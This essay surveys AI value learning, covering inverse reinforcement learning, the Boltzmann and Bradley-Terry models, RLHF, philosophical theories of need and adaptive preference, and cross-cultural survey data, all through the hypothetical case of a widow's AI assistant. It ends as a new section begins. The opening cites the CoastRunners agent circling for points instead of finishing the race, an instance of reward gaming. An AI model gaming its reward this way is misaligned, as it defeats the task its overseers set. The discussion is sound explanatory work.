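# Can an AI infer what people need? Value learning when people disagree about human nature

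## Needs, wants and the basic tools of value learning

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system infer what people value from their behaviour, words and ratings, instead of giving it a fixed goal written in advance. It is part of AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act reliably in accordance with human values. It is appealing because nobody has produced a full written account of what people care about, and small errors in a written goal can have large effects. For example, *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) describes an artificial agent trained to maximise its score in the racing game CoastRunners. The agent went round in circles collecting points and never finished the race.

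Learning from people avoids that trap but leaves open what the system should learn about them. People ask for things, choose things, regret some of their choices, and go without things they badly need. The people the system learns from also disagree about what human beings need.

### Four things an assistant might serve

In a hypothetical case, Ruth, whose husband died two months ago, has an AI assistant that handles her messages and diary. She tells it to decline every invitation.

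The assistant could do what Ruth says. The usual worry is that it would take her too literally, as when King Midas got exactly what he asked for. Ruth probably wasn't thinking of her granddaughter's wedding or the clinic's invitation to a check-up. A better assistant would work out what she meant, which already takes a good deal of knowledge about Ruth and about how people talk. But as Gabriel points out, even an intention that the system understands perfectly may rest on bad information or bad reasoning.

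Or it could serve what she chooses. Economists call the preferences that show in behaviour revealed preferences. Suppose Ruth has left every message from her old lunch club unanswered since the funeral, but picks up whenever her sister rings and talks for an hour. Her choices then suggest something narrower than her words do, perhaps that she cannot face groups. Choices are plentiful, and a system can observe them without asking questions. But they are informative only about situations a person has already faced, and Ruth made most of her choices before she was widowed.

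A third possibility is what Ruth would endorse on reflection, if she were well informed and thinking clearly. A year from now she may be grateful for the silence, or may wish someone had kept contact possible. To aim at what she would endorse, the system must correct the preferences it observes, and Gabriel notes that the approach is then no longer strictly empirical, because somebody must supply the correction. Good information also does not guarantee good ends. In a well-known example from John Rawls, a brilliant mathematician knows all her options and wants above all to count the blades of grass on Harvard's lawns.

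Finally, the assistant could serve what Ruth needs. Gabriel's nearest category is interest or well-being, which is what is best for a person "objectively speaking". One advantage of this aim is that the assistant would not help anyone to harm themselves. Gabriel also regards disagreement about the core elements of well-being as fairly narrow, a claim researchers can check with surveys. But Ruth's need does not appear in any message or diary entry, so someone has to infer it, and may be quite sure of an inference that is wrong.

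### Need, want, value and well-being

A *need* is something a person must have to avoid serious harm or to live well, whether or not they want it. A *want*, or preference, is what a person would choose or says they would choose, even if it is not good for them. *Well-being* is how well a person's life goes for that person, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Well-Being* also explains. *Value* is the loosest term. In ordinary use, a person's values are what they hold to be good or worth promoting. *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* (2024) defines values more precisely, following the philosopher Charles Taylor, as the criteria people choose by when those criteria are not merely means to something else. A preference depends on how the person currently understands the options. For example, Ruth may value loyalty to her husband's memory and prefer, this month, to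 express it by staying in.

"Need" takes more care, because in one everyday use the word doesn't imply that the thing needed is important. *To Have a Need* (Colton, 2023) separates goal needs, such as a smoker's need for a match, from welfare needs, such as the need for a toothbrush or a friend. Only welfare needs matter here. On Colton's account, a person needs something if, for some stretch of time, their life would go better with it than without it, and would be closer to a certain minimum level. Philosophers disagree about where that minimum lies. Some put it at a barely decent life, others at flourishing, and Colton at a life that is going well in the ordinary sense. Colton also extends the analysis to risk. People need seatbelts although most journeys end safely, and in the same way Ruth might need company because isolation makes a bad year more likely, even if she would have come through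 alone.

On this account, to say that someone needs something is to say what would happen without it. Ruth's diary records what she did, but it doesn't directly show how her spring would have gone otherwise.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Needs in Moral and Political Philosophy* lists companionship with food, drink and bodily security among the needs that seem to carry moral weight. It also distinguishes a general need from one that is unmet now. Everybody needs sleep, but someone who has just woken from a good night does not need a bed. Similarly, Ruth may share the general human need for company and have enough of it this week. A need also differs from a *satisfier*, which is a particular way of meeting it. The lunch club and her sister's calls are both satisfiers of the need for company, so Ruth can decline every invitation and still get the company she needs. An assistant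 that overrode her because "people need company" could be correct about people in general but still misjudge what Ruth needs. Philosophers hold rival theories about which things count as needs and who is in a position to know.

A machine can serve people's wants well and their needs badly. People want harmful things because they do not know the consequences, because they have an addiction, or because they discount the future too steeply. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) gives the example of a link that a person clicks without benefiting from it. An *adaptive preference*, a want that has shrunk or shifted to fit poor circumstances, is harder to spot. Gabriel takes the point from the economist Amartya Sen, who observed that people with little opportunity and little hope may reconcile themselves to deprivation more easily than others do. If Ruth has concluded that nobody really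 wants a widow at the table, her wish to stay at home is an adaptive preference. An assistant that clears her diary gives her what she wants and may score well on every measure of her satisfaction with it.

None of this settles what the assistant may do. The *Well-Being* entry points out that a theory of well-being has no direct moral implications. One can believe that company would be good for Ruth and also that nobody is entitled to press it on her.

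### From behaviour to a number

The technical work starts from two objects. A *reward function* R gives each situation or action a number for how good it is. A *policy* π is a full description of what someone does in each situation; π(a | s) is the probability of action a in situation s. In ordinary reinforcement learning the designer writes R, and the system finds by trial and error a policy that collects as much reward as possible over time:

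U = R(s₁, a₁) + R(s₂, a₂) + … + R(s_T, a_T)

This format leaves things out before any learning begins, because each number depends only on the present situation and action. If Ruth promised her husband to keep singing in the choir, the promise counts only if someone has included it in the description of the situation. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) add that two options can be so different in kind that neither is better and they aren't equal, which a single scale cannot represent. Their example is a choice between living in a democratic country with a severe risk of poverty and living securely elsewhere without political freedom.

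*Inverse reinforcement learning* runs the problem backwards. The system starts from the policy it observes, assumes that the policy serves the person well, and looks for a reward function that would make this true. It wants an R for which

E[U | π_observed] ≥ E[U | π] for every policy π,

where E means the average over whatever chance may bring. From Ruth's empty diary it might infer a high reward for quiet evenings. Many other reward functions pass the same test, including one that gives zero to everything, and proofs about what behaviour can reveal show how deep this ambiguity runs.

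Nobody acts optimally all the time, so researchers need a *human model*, an assumption about how a person's values, beliefs and biases turn into behaviour. The usual choice is the Boltzmann model, which takes its name from statistical mechanics:

P(a) ∝ exp(β Q(a))

P(a) is the probability that the person picks a, and Q(a) is the total value they can expect from it, including later consequences. The number β measures how reliably they pick the better option. At β = 0 they choose at random, and as β grows without limit they always choose the best. Suppose Ruth turns down nine invitations in ten. With two options, the formula gives β × (Q(decline) − Q(accept)) = ln 9, or about 2.2. If the designer sets β to 1, the system infers that staying in is better for her by 2.2 units. If the designer sets β to 0.2, the gap becomes 11 units. Her refusals determine only the product, so the strength of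 the preference the system infers depends on how reliable the designer assumes her choices are.

A worse problem is that the Boltzmann model allows for random slips, but real people also make the same kind of error repeatedly. If grief makes Ruth expect every lunch to be worse than it would be, the model will treat her repeated error as a preference. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would replace random noise with a model of people who reason sensibly with limited time and attention. Decisions made after longer deliberation would then count for more, so a refusal Ruth made in two seconds would weigh less than one she had slept on. This seems an improvement, though it helps less if she deliberates for two months but is grieving the whole time.

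How much this matters depends on what the system is meant to do. The online essay *What is ambitious value learning?* distinguishes imitation, which at best matches what people already do, from learning what people care about so that a machine can pursue it better than they can. A system that imitates Ruth can decline invitations as she would without a theory of her mistakes, but one meant to do better by her than she does herself must identify which of her choices were mistakes. One suggestion in the discussion below the essay is to distrust people's actions but trust what they say about how they want their lives to go. This is a reasonable rule of thumb, but it doesn't help with Ruth, because what she says is what's in doubt.

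### From ratings to an assistant

*Preference learning* replaces watching with asking. People see two options and mark the better one, and the system fits a reward r to their answers with the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A over B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(x) = 1 / (1 + exp(−x))

This is the Boltzmann model again, with two options and β set to 1. Suppose raters compare two replies to Ruth's request. Reply A confirms that the assistant has declined everything. Reply B does the same and asks whether to leave the sister's invitation open. If 75 per cent of raters pick A, then r(A) − r(B) = ln 3, or about 1.1. This difference is the same whether every rater leans mildly towards A or three quarters firmly favour A and the rest firmly favour B.

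To build an assistant, developers begin with a language model that has learned to predict text, and usually train it further on example answers by human writers. They collect comparisons like the one above and adjust a reward model, itself usually a language model with a single number as its output, so as to make this quantity small on average:

−log sigmoid(r(preferred reply) − r(other reply))

Then they train the assistant's policy π to produce replies y to prompts x that score highly, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model π₀. They maximise the average of

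r(x, y) − λ log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)),

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty keeps the policy from wandering into strange text that happens to score well. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, and developers have used it for ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude. The feedback usually comes from paid raters, few of whom have met anyone in Ruth's position. It also loses detail on the way. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) describes how the raters for InstructGPT, ChatGPT's predecessor, considered whether answers were helpful, honest and harmless, after which the training collapsed their feedback into a single reward signal. A deep moral conviction and a passing taste for shorter answers went into the same number.

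Developers now use written principles alongside the ratings. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI method, an AI system judges outputs against a list of principles, so that people need not review each one (Anthropic's account is reproduced on Longterm Wiki). Anthropic's current document, *Claude's Constitution*, goes well beyond a list. In it, Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues (2026) describe at length the values and behaviour that the company intends for its assistant Claude. They say the text has a crucial role in training, but concede that Claude may not always behave as it describes. Such principles let a developer state outright what ratings convey only by accident, for instance that a user's long-term interests count as well as the request, but someone has to decide these matters in advance.

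Value learning grew from a small literature. In 2000, Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell posed the problem of inferring rewards from behaviour in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, partly to teach machines skilled behaviour and partly to find out what reward a natural system pursues. Dewey (2011), in *Learning What to Value*, gave the wider project its name. Dewey's "value learners" assign probabilities to many possible utility functions and update them as evidence comes in, provided that someone has specified what counts as evidence. Russell's book *Human Compatible* (2019) brought the idea to a general audience. In Russell's proposal, a machine's only objective is to realise human preferences, it starts out uncertain what they are, and human behaviour is its ultimate source of information about them. Russell uses "preferences" to cover everything a person might care about, so the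 term has to include needs as well, which it may not be able to do.

### Three sources of doubt

An assistant handling Ruth's request can be wrong about Ruth, about people in general, or about what is good for a person, and different evidence is relevant to each.

The most familiar kind of doubt is about what this particular person is like. Ruth may have always recovered from bad times alone. Her sister's calls may be enough for her, or they may be the only contact she has left. More observation would help, and asking her directly might too.

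No amount of data about Ruth will show whether newly bereaved people who withdraw usually come back on their own, or whether, and by how much, grief distorts people's forecasts of how a lunch will go. Those answers have to come from studies of many people, and they enter the calculation through the human model, in β and in any biases the designer includes. Where psychologists disagree, the designer must take a side or find a way to carry the disagreement through the calculation.

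Even if we knew everything about Ruth and about human psychology, we could still be unsure what counts as good for a person. Suppose everyone agreed that Ruth, left to herself, would feel calm, get just what she asked for, and lose touch with all her friends within a year. A hedonist, who identifies well-being with the balance of pleasure over pain, could call that a good year. So could someone who identifies well-being with getting what one currently wants. Someone who counts friendship as good in itself, wanted or not, would call it a loss, even if they agreed with the other two about every fact of Ruth's life.

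In practice the three are hard to separate. Ruth's refusals are evidence about her only if we assume something about how grieving people choose, and calling a refusal a mistake assumes a view of what is good for her. Ratings don't record these differences at all. One rater may mark down reply B because Ruth sounds like a private person, another because he believes mourners recover best when left alone, and a third because he thinks adults should get what they ask for. Each judgment lowers r(B) in the same way.

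## Philosophical arguments about what people need and who can know it

Deciding what Ruth needs takes a theory of what makes something a need. Much of the modern debate goes back to the philosopher David Wiggins. Planners who wanted new ring roads in London had calculated that a vast number of small time savings for motorists outweighed the destruction of people's homes and communities. Reader recounts in *A Philosophy of Need* that this outraged Wiggins and led him to a lifelong search for arguments on behalf of need. Wiggins also rejected the idea that prudence means satisfying as many of one's preferences as possible. He thought a sensible person spends more effort asking what to prefer and what someone like them vitally needs.

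### Needs and serious harm

Wiggins is interested in the sense of "need" in which people need whatever they must have to avoid harm. Colton explains that a person needs x in this sense if, at some later time, they have x in every realistic future in which they are unharmed. A future is realistic if it shares the person's actual past and people could bring it about without doing anything unacceptable. Someone without shoes therefore needs money for a pair even though they could steal one, because stealing is unacceptable.

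The word "every" makes Wiggins's test strict. Suppose Ruth has a one in five chance of lasting isolation if she refuses all invitations, and a one in ten chance if she keeps up a weekly lunch. She comes to no harm in most futures without the lunch, so she doesn't need it by Wiggins's test. She might need it on Colton's account, which also covers risk.

Wiggins also asks how bad the harm would be, how urgent it is to prevent it, whether the person could adapt to going without, and whether something else would do. A need is vital when the harm is grave, adapting is hardly possible, and substitutes are scarce. An observer would have to find out whether calls from Ruth's sister can replace the lunches.

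All this assumes that harm is more than not getting what one wants. Otherwise, a need would just be whatever it takes to satisfy a want. Thomson (1997), in *Deseos y Necesidades* ("Desires and Needs"), starts from Socrates' question of whether we desire things because they are good or they are good because we desire them. If desire made things good, it would not matter what people desired, only that they got it. Thomson concludes that desire is a guide to value, though sometimes a bad one.

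The obvious repair, counting only the desires of a well-informed person, is not enough, because someone who knows all the facts but is bored or low may still want what is bad for them. R. G. Frey, who defends a version of this repair, therefore also excludes desires that come from anger, drink, depression or force. Thomson replies that such a list has no end. A designer who tells a value-learning system to discount choices people make in grief is adding to the same list.

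Thomson proposes that interests lie behind desires. People may chase status because they want to belong, then work so hard for it that they neglect their friends and defeat that interest. Ruth's refusals might come from an interest in peace, or from an interest in belonging that a room full of couples would hurt. The proposal seems right about people, but it is hard to apply. Thomson has a clear standard of evidence for needs, the causal link between a lack and a harm, but offers no comparable test for which interest lies behind a desire, so a system could attribute almost any interest to Ruth.

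### The objection that every need hides a goal

Sceptics deny that need is a distinct idea. Brian Barry argued that "A needs X" is always short for "A needs X in order to Y". Mary might need a hat, for example, in order to avoid sunburn. The interesting argument is then about Y, and the word "need" adds nothing to it. Kenneth Minogue worried that if needs create obligations, governments can use them to justify expanding at the expense of freedom. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy adds that many people now regard refrigeration, central heating and internet access as needs, though they once counted as wants. A need might then be just a desire that society has come to expect people to satisfy.

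Wiggins replies that some claims about need already include the purpose in their meaning: nobody asks, for example, what a baby needs a clean nappy for. Thomson responds to Minogue that oppressors can misuse almost any evaluative term, which is a reason to challenge the misuse and keep the term.

Fletcher, in *Needing and Necessity*, uses linguistics to make a newer version of the sceptical case. On Angelika Kratzer's analysis, a sentence with "must" means that something holds in every possibility that meets a standard set by the context. Fletcher extends this to "needs". "Hillary needs water" and "Hillary needs 2,383 delegates to win the nomination" then use the word in the same sense but with different standards. If the standard in the first sentence is avoiding harm, then the need matters morally because of the harm, and need isn't a fundamental idea in ethics. Fletcher is arguing against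 the ambitious claim that moral philosophy should be built around needs. Some needs may still matter much more than others.

The sceptics seem right that every claim of need contains a standard. That doesn't make the standard arbitrary, since people can argue about what counts as harm and investigate what causes it. But a designer who tells a machine to serve needs has to specify which harms count and how bad they must be.

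A need does not always outrank a want. James Griffin imagines a group of scholars who would rather have a library extension than exercise equipment. It would be odd to insist on the equipment, even though it serves their health, which is a need, and the library serves only an informed desire.

### Universal lists

In *A Theory of Human Need* (1991), Len Doyal and Ian Gough try to derive needs from what any way of life requires. Gough sets out the argument in *Lists and thresholds*. He defines serious harm as "fundamental disablement in the pursuit of one's vision of the good", which differs from merely feeling anxious or unhappy. People pursue what they value by taking part in some form of social life, so everyone has an interest in being able to take part, whatever their aims. Taking part requires a living, working body and a mind that can deliberate and choose, so the basic needs are health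 and autonomy. Autonomy depends on a person's mental capacities, understanding of their own culture, and opportunities to act.

Doyal and Gough then use social science to identify intermediate needs, such as nutritious food, economic security and "significant primary relationships", and propose statistics for measuring them. Soper's essay on their book, also titled *A Theory of Human Need*, explains why this step is the risky one. Even a committed relativist can agree that people need whatever life and the good require, but that statement is too abstract to guide what to provide. A more specific list is more likely to present one culture's idea of a good life as a universal need. Soper still supports the project, because relativism gives people an excuse to ignore the deprivation of others. Under the theory, Ruth's assistant should check that she has significant primary relationships, but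 the theory doesn't settle whether two phone calls a week from her sister are enough.

Martha Nussbaum lists ten capabilities that she argues a just society must secure for everyone up to a threshold. She and Amartya Sen use "functioning" for something a person does or is, such as being well nourished, and "capability" for the real option of doing or being it. Gough reports that two of the ten, practical reason and affiliation with others, organise all the rest, and that more of one capability cannot make up for a lack of another. Nussbaum first derived the list in the manner of Aristotle, from areas of experience in which nearly every human being has to make choices.

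Because Nussbaum counts options, she would require only that Ruth be able to attend things, not that she actually attend. A year of automatically refusing invitations, as Ruth asks, would respect each of her choices but could remove the option, because people stop inviting someone who always refuses. The observer would have to track whether Ruth could still go to the lunch club if she changed her mind.

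The economist Manfred Max-Neef makes the strongest claim to universality. In *Development and Human Needs*, he holds that fundamental human needs are few and are the same in all cultures and periods, while the satisfiers, or ways of meeting those needs, vary. One satisfier can serve several needs, and one need may take several satisfiers. The lunch club may have given Ruth company, a hot meal and a reason to get dressed, and her sister's calls replace only the company. The distinction also explains much apparent disagreement, for instance between people who recover by listening to music and people who have to walk up mountains. But a defender can treat any apparent difference in needs as a difference in satisfiers, so it is hard to see what evidence would count against the claim that needs are universal.

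### The dispute about human nature

These theories depend to different degrees on what human beings have in common.

If people share a biological nature, a rational nature, or both, all the accounts are tenable, though they may still disagree about particular needs. Nussbaum's Aristotelian account depends most on this assumption, because it derives its list from the general form of a human life. Doyal and Gough assume only that people everywhere act on reasons and live among others, not that everyone has the same goals.

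If culture shapes human nature, David Miller's account fits best. Miller thinks people suffer harm when they cannot live a minimally decent life in their own society, which makes literacy a need in any technologically advanced society but not everywhere. Thomson's account is also compatible with this view, because it allows needs to vary between cultures, provided a person cannot choose or escape them. Thomson adds that nature and society cannot be neatly separated.

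Doyal and Gough would dispute the supposition. They argue that severe depression brings hopelessness and lack of energy in widely different cultures, and disables people in similar ways, even where those cultures explain it in incompatible ways. Nussbaum argues instead that anyone who rejects universal values out of respect for people's choices already accepts one universal value, that people should have the chance to choose. Her argument only works against relativists who care about choice. Surveys are needed to find out how far people actually agree about needs.

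On a third view, no fact about human nature could ground norms, either because there is no common nature or because facts about what people are like do not settle how they should live. This view undermines Nussbaum's original derivation of her list. She later started from the idea of a life worthy of human dignity and presented the list as something that people with different philosophies could all accept. Claassen and Düwell (2012), in *The Foundations of Capability Theory*, object that a dignified human life cannot serve as the criterion she wants. Doyal and Gough's argument still holds in a conditional form, since anyone who has aims has a reason to want health and autonomy. The third view is also compatible with needs that depend on a chosen goal, as the sceptics said.

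Fardell (2022), in *Well-Being as Need Satisfaction*, argues that people have personal needs, which are the practical demands of their deepest commitments, such as to a vocation, a relationship or a faith. Nobody else has to share these commitments. The standard objection is that a would-be painter needs canvases only because of an ambition they could drop. Fardell replies that people can't drop real commitments at will. Personal needs also have no substitutes. If Ruth feels bound to mourn her husband privately for a year, no number of pleasant lunches makes up for ending her mourning early, but a reward function that adds everything up would let enough lunches outweigh the commitment.

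### Whether people know their own needs

Philosophers who discuss how people know their needs have mostly said that people feel them. McLeod (2011), in *Knowledge of Need*, argues that nobody feels a need. Al, on a long country walk, sees a pub and says that he needs a drink. He feels thirst. If he feels thirsty, he is thirsty, but it doesn't follow that he needs a drink, because he may have taken a medicine that causes thirst. Or he may have a stomach injury, so that his body needs water but he should not drink. Needs can also exist without feeling, as they do in trees.

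McLeod compares needs to medical conditions, which have symptoms that patients report and signs that others observe. Neither is the condition itself. A person with a recurring pain in the knee may reasonably conclude that something is wrong, without knowing whether to take a painkiller, have an operation or do exercises. Getting from the evidence to the need takes an inference:

1. People who show these signs generally need X.
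2. This person shows these signs.
3. Nothing else we know, such as a medicine that causes thirst, explains the signs away.
4. So this person probably needs X.

People learn the first premise by observing many cases. Gardeners see roses wither without water, and the best explanation is that roses cannot flourish without it. People therefore know their own needs the same way they know other people's, by inference and testimony. McLeod still thinks people are normally the better authority on their own everyday needs, but a doctor can know that a patient needs dialysis before the patient does.

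If McLeod is right, feeling lonely would be evidence that Ruth needs company, and feeling calm would be evidence that she doesn't, but neither would be conclusive. Grief could work like Al's medicine and make her feelings a poor guide. Thomson adds that people may not know how a lack would affect them if they have never experienced it. Ruth, newly widowed after a long marriage, may never have spent months alone.

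However, the inference is much weaker for company than for water. McLeod mostly discusses the needs people have as living organisms, and sets aside what they need to be good or capable agents. All roses die without water, but many people who withdraw after a death come to no harm. Depression could also make Ruth refuse invitations and damage her health, so her isolation and poor health would occur together even if company did her no good. An assistant that sees only her diary and sleep record cannot tell whether depression or a lack of company is harming her.

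### Adaptive preferences

Adaptive preferences make it even harder to rely on what people say about themselves. In *Sour Grapes* (1983), Jon Elster discussed the fox who cannot reach the grapes and decides they are sour. Elster was concerned with how the preference came about. The fox's desire shrank without his noticing, to spare him frustration. Someone who deliberately learns to want less, as a Stoic might, has done something different, even if they end up wanting the same things.

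Nussbaum looks at the content of the preference as well. She discusses women in a poor part of India who had accepted malnutrition and unreliable water because they had known nothing else. She says their contentment does not show that all was well, since they lacked capabilities on her list. Serene Khader, in *Adaptive Preferences and Women's Empowerment* (2011), combines the two approaches, treating a preference as suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, formed under bad conditions, and would probably change under better ones. Khader denies that people with such preferences lack autonomy. She holds that they are often making the best trade-off available to them, so an outsider should work out with them what to change.

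An obvious danger of this idea is that once an observer has classified Ruth's wish as adaptive, the observer can dismiss anything she says against that diagnosis, and may treat her protests as further symptoms. Nussbaum uses a list to spot such preferences, and Begon argues in *Policy Without Paternalism* that Nussbaum's account is also open to the charge of paternalism, or overruling people for their own good. Begon would redefine capabilities as opportunities to exercise control in certain areas of life, which leaves more room for people whose lives are unusual and who are content with them.

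Khader's third condition offers the best protection because it is a testable prediction. If Ruth stays at home because she thinks nobody wants a widow at the table, a friend could offer to collect her and sit beside her. If she still prefers to stay in, the diagnosis is less likely to be right. To answer Elster's question, an observer would need to know how her wish to stay home developed, and Ruth is probably the only witness.

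### Where the accounts disagree about Ruth

Suppose Ruth eats and sleeps well, manages her own money, talks to her sister twice a week, and feels bound to a year of private mourning. Her chance of lasting isolation is still one in five without the weekly lunch and one in ten with it.

| Account | What an observer would have to measure | Likely advice |
|---|---|---|
| Wiggins | Whether she can avoid serious harm without the lunch | Decline everything |
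| Colton | How far the lunch reduces her risk, and where the threshold lies | Keep the lunch open |
| Doyal and Gough | Her health, her ability to decide and act, and her close relationships | Decline, and watch for signs of depression |
| Nussbaum | Whether she could still join in if she wished | Decline in a way that keeps invitations coming |
| Max-Neef | Which needs the lunch met, and what meets them now | Decline, and look for other satisfiers |
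| Thomson | Which interest lies behind her refusals, and what harm follows from neglecting it | Depends on the interest |
| Fardell | Whether her mourning is a commitment or a passing mood | Decline everything |

The sharpest conflict is between Colton, who gives weight to the risk, and Fardell, who gives weight to the commitment. More data about Ruth could show how great the risk is and how deep the commitment is, but not which should take priority. Fardell thinks personal needs serve a different purpose from the minimal needs that others must help people meet, so one could accept that Ruth has both, but her assistant would still have to decide how to reply to the lunch club.

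### Needs-aware AI

In *Needs-aware Artificial Intelligence*, Ryan Watkins and Soheil Human (2022) propose building the concept of need into AI systems. They want developers to define and measure needs and judge systems by how well they meet them, so that AI moves from "chasing wants" to serving needs. They cite McLeod as having questioned whether people can know their needs at all. This overstates McLeod's view, which is that people often do know their needs, though not by feeling.

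In a longer article, Human and Watkins (2022) point out that scholars have no agreed definition to give developers, and that health care alone has at least five. They also foresee that a system might watch someone's behaviour and infer that the person is satisfying a certain need, while the person sees it differently. Among possible tools they mention the computer scientist Judea Pearl's formulas for the probability of necessity. If Ruth goes to the lunches and avoids isolation, this is the probability that she would have become isolated without them:

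P(isolated without lunches | went to lunches and was not isolated)

This comes close to what philosophers mean by a need, but it is hard to measure. Suppose a randomised trial matched the invented figures for Ruth, with 20 per cent of people isolated without lunches and 10 per cent with them. The lunches would then save at least 10 per cent of everyone in the trial from isolation, and possibly as many as 20 per cent if they also caused isolation in others. Dividing these figures by the 90 per cent who are not isolated with lunches gives a probability of necessity between 11 and 22 per cent. The trial cannot narrow this range because nobody can observe the same person both with and without the lunches.

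Someone would also have to decide what probability is high enough to act on, and how little contact counts as isolation. Watkins and Human stress that whoever defines needs holds power, often without anyone noticing, because calling something a need suggests there is no alternative to it. Definitions of need affect who gets resources and whose claims come first. An AI system that determines what a patient needs, and what would satisfy that need, has far more power than one that only offers options for care. The Stanford Encyclopedia responds to such worries that people in need can take part in the decision, as Doyal and Gough propose. Before it starts counting her phone calls, Ruth's assistant could ask her how long a silence should be cause for concern.

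## Survey evidence on which needs people share

Surveys can partly test Gabriel's claim that people disagree only narrowly about the core of well-being. Pollsters now ask the same questions in most countries. Researchers usually study needs indirectly. They ask to what extent people have something, such as friends or enough to eat, ask separately how their lives are going, and check whether the two rise and fall together across cultures.

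### Maslow's list and Maslow's order

The psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed the most famous list of needs in 1943. It begins with bodily needs such as food, followed by safety, love and belonging, esteem, and self-actualisation, which means fulfilling one's potential. Maslow thought people feel these needs in roughly that order, so someone who is starving cares little about esteem. If he was right, an AI could use the order to set priorities, sorting out Ruth's heating and pension before the lunch club.

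In *Needs and Subjective Well-Being Around the World* (2011), Louis Tay and Ed Diener analyzed Gallup World Poll answers from more than 60,000 people in 123 countries. They grouped the questions under six needs: food and shelter, safety, social support, respect, mastery, and autonomy. They compared how well people's needs were met with how they rated their lives on a ladder from 0 to 10, and with their recent good and bad feelings.

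People whose needs were better met reported higher well-being across the regions of the world. There was less support for Maslow's order, because each need had its own link with well-being, largely regardless of whether a person had met the others. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau, Diener calls Maslow's theory "largely correct" but adds that people can report good relationships and self-actualisation while they still lack food or safety. Calling the theory largely correct seems generous, since the order is what distinguishes it from other lists of needs. Someone short of both money and friends would probably benefit from making friends even while still short of money.

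Ladder ratings were most closely associated with food and shelter, while good feelings were associated with company and respect. A system that judged Ruth's year by ladder ratings would therefore give more weight to her finances, while one that used her daily mood would give more weight to her company at lunch.

### Needs that people do not value

The psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan developed self-determination theory, which has a shorter list of three basic psychological needs: autonomy (acting willingly), competence (feeling capable of getting results) and relatedness (feeling close to others). Autonomy differs from independence, since someone who gladly follows a parent's advice is still autonomous. A person who lives alone because of pressure is not autonomous, and that pressure can come from within. If Ruth stays at home only because she feels that widows ought to, her refusals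 frustrate her autonomy even though nobody is forcing her.

*Clarifying Eudaimonia and Psychological Functioning to Complement Evaluative and Experiential Well-Being* gives the theory's three tests for a need: satisfying it should make people feel better, frustrating it should make them feel worse, and satisfying it over a long period should improve how they function. A single survey can provide evidence on the first two tests but hardly any on the third.

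Relativist critics expect people to benefit mainly from the things that they or their culture value. Chen, Vansteenkiste and colleagues (2014), in *Basic psychological need satisfaction, need frustration, and need strength across four cultures*, tested this directly. In their first study, 324 Chinese school pupils and 359 Belgian psychology students rated how far they had each need satisfied, how important it was to them, and their own self-esteem and depressive symptoms. The test amounts to fitting an equation like this one for each need:

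W = a + bS + cV + d(S × V)

One more unit of need satisfaction (S) adds b + dV to well-being (W), where V is how much the person values the need. If the relativists are right, d should be clearly positive, because people who value a need more should gain more from satisfying it. If the need is universal, b should be positive and d close to zero.

The estimates of d were 0.01 for autonomy, 0.05 for relatedness and −0.02 for competence, none of them distinguishable from zero. The estimates of b were 0.36 for autonomy and 0.41 for competence, but only 0.04 for relatedness. Students with closer relationships had higher self-esteem and fewer depressive symptoms, but this link nearly disappeared once the model included the other two needs.

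A second study, of 1,051 university students in Belgium, China, Peru and the United States, used a better questionnaire and supported the theory more strongly. It measured how much students wished each need were better met, instead of how much they valued it. This time, having each of the three needs met, including relatedness, independently predicted life satisfaction and vitality. The links were about equally strong in the four countries, and just as strong among students who had little desire for the need.

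This is good evidence against the simplest relativism, with two reservations. Hardly anyone in the first study was indifferent to other people, so there were few people on whom to test the claim that indifference doesn't matter. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average importance of relatedness was 4.68 in Belgium and 4.40 in China. The Chinese answers about autonomy were also noisy, with a reliability of 0.47, where 1 would mean that the questions agreed perfectly. Chen and colleagues used a model that allows for such noise but still advise caution about that result.

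They also mention earlier research showing that people who avoid close attachments call relationships unimportant and yet benefit from them. So if Ruth says she doesn't need anybody, she may be wrong. But these results are averages over groups, mostly students around age 20, and nobody in either study was asked to give up a period of mourning.

### The same needs with different weights

People who agree on a short list of needs can still disagree about how much each one matters. An older study that Chen and colleagues cite found that satisfaction with oneself and one's freedom predicted life satisfaction more strongly in individualist countries. Chen and colleagues reply that critics often measure autonomy as independence, and that people in different cultures may come to feel the same willingness in different ways. Both the finding and the reply could be right, because the need for autonomy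 may be universal even if making one's own decisions satisfies it better in Chicago than in Beijing.

The largest recent source on such differences is a survey of 202,898 people in 22 countries. *The Global Flourishing Study* (VanderWeele, Johnson and colleagues, 2025) uses it to compare how well people's lives are going. Respondents answered twelve questions on a scale from 0 to 10, two each on happiness, health, meaning, character, relationships and financial security. Country averages across the twelve questions ranged from 5.89 in Japan to 8.10 in Indonesia.

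Some patterns held nearly everywhere. Married people reported higher flourishing than divorced people in almost every country, and employed people higher than unemployed people. But the size of the gaps varied enormously:

| Comparison | Largest gap | Smallest gap |
|---|---|---|
| Employed over unemployed | 1.50 (United States) | 0.09 (Kenya) |
| Married over divorced | 0.92 (Israel) | 0.10 (Argentina) |
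| Worship more than weekly over never | 2.33 (Hong Kong) | 0.15 (India) |

Jobs, marriages and congregations are satisfiers, or means of meeting needs. A job may provide income, competence and company in one country but much less of them in another, where family or informal work provides them. This could explain why the differences in flourishing between groups vary by country. In India and Tanzania, for example, married people reported lower flourishing than single people. But the comparisons are descriptive and the groups differ in other ways too, so there are other possible explanations.

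The index counts every question equally, which is itself a choice of weights. Including the two questions about money moves Brazil from ninth to fifteenth of the 22 countries and Hong Kong from sixteenth to eleventh. The choice of a single summary question matters too. *Life Satisfaction is More Strongly Correlated with Flourishing Than Cantril's Ladder*, which also uses data from *The Global Flourishing Study*, states its finding in its title. Tay and Diener used Cantril's ladder.

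VanderWeele and colleagues warn against reading the national averages as a ranking, because translations differ and people in different countries use a 0-to-10 scale differently. The sample also includes no low-income country, so it provides little evidence about needs where hunger is common.

### What people want from AI

People may agree that everyone needs company but disagree about whether a machine should provide it. Three recent surveys asked about machines in different ways.

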